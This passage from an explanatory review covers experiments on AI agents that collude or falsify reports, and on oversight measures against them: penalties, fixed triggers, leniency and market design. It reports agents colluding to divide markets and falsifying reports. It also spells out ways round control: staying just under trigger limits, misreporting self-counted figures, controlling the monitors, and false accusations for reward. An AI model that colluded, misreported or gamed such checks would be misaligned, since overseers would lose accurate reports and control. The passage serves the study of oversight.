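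Removing the cause of the collusion worked better. After Cahyono told the colluding agents that they could now send complete records, they accepted only 2 of 135 planted pieces of faulty work. This is weak evidence about agents that want power, because these agents had been breaking a rule that made their task impossible. But if agents falsify reports because the overseer's required format leaves no room for the truth, changing the format may help more than changing the agents.

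### Triggers fixed in advance

An overseer can also decide beforehand what she will do if a certain number passes a limit. She then needs only that number, and no one can talk her out of acting on it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested automatic triggers in a simulated market. Two firms run by AI agents repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. The firms could raise prices by dividing the market, each specialising in different goods. A simple program, not a language model, checked for warning signs such as specialisation. It then issued warnings, took 35% to 100% of a firm's profits for the round, or suspended the firm.

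The researchers ran the market 90 times under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 44% when the agents' instructions contained a written ban, a difference that could be due to chance. With the triggers, the rate fell to 5.6%.

The threat of punishment alone wasn't enough, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. The firms in the market also received public notices about the rules and penalties. In Cahyono's experiment, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect. Adding a message that named the violation cut collusion from 83% to 19% of episodes with one model, but only from 100% to 82% and 86% with the other two. Agents may need to know what a penalty is for, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

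Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just below the limits that set off fixed triggers. Suppose the ruler's guards close the bridges whenever a governor brings more than 300 soldiers within a day's march of the capital. Two governors could bring 290 each, 580 in total, and the guards would leave the bridges open.

A trigger also needs a number that the agents can't falsify and a response that they can't resist. The simulated market met both conditions, because software recorded what the firms produced and deducted the fines. A governor who counts his own soldiers can report 290 when he has 900, and if the guards at the bridge work for him, even an accurate count won't stop him.

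### Which measures researchers have tested on AI agents

Idowu and colleagues describe their paper as mainly conceptual. They refer to some earlier experiments but didn't test their proposals themselves. The table also includes later tests and others that Cahyono cites.

| **Human measure** | **Version for AI agents** | **Tests on AI agents** |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalties** | Lower scores, loss of tools or exclusion | Several, with mixed results |
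| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Immunity for the first agent to confess, or rewards for reporting others | A related test, in which agents lost a deposit if caught, reduced collusion |
| **Monitoring and audits** | Shadow agents, random checks and triggers | Triggers worked in one simulated market, and monitoring combined with message limits helped in simulated auctions |
| **Market design** | Fewer messages, more agents or a mixture of models | Mixed results for mixing models |
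| **Governance** | Rotation, separate oversight, gradual release and shutdown | Replacing one agent often failed, and Idowu and colleagues report no tests of the others against collusion |

The best result for penalties comes from a 2024 experiment by Chica and co-authors with simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Collusion almost disappeared as the penalty for charging above the market average grew. These programs don't read or write messages, so the result may have little bearing on agents built on language models.

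Evidence conflicts on whether mixing different models reduces collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and co-authors in which a larger and more varied group of AI agents colluded less. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. When Cahyono replaced a colluder with a different model and kept the reward in place, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

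Rewards for reporting could also lead an agent to accuse a rival falsely, or lead two agents to take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. A developer can evade a penalty by slightly changing the punished agent and releasing it under a new name.

Idowu and colleagues also warn that the measures can interfere with one another. Limiting messages between agents makes plotting harder, but it can also make it harder for an agent to report a plot. If the ruler stops the governors from writing to one another and lets them send her only tax figures, a loyal governor who hears of a revolt has no way to tell her.
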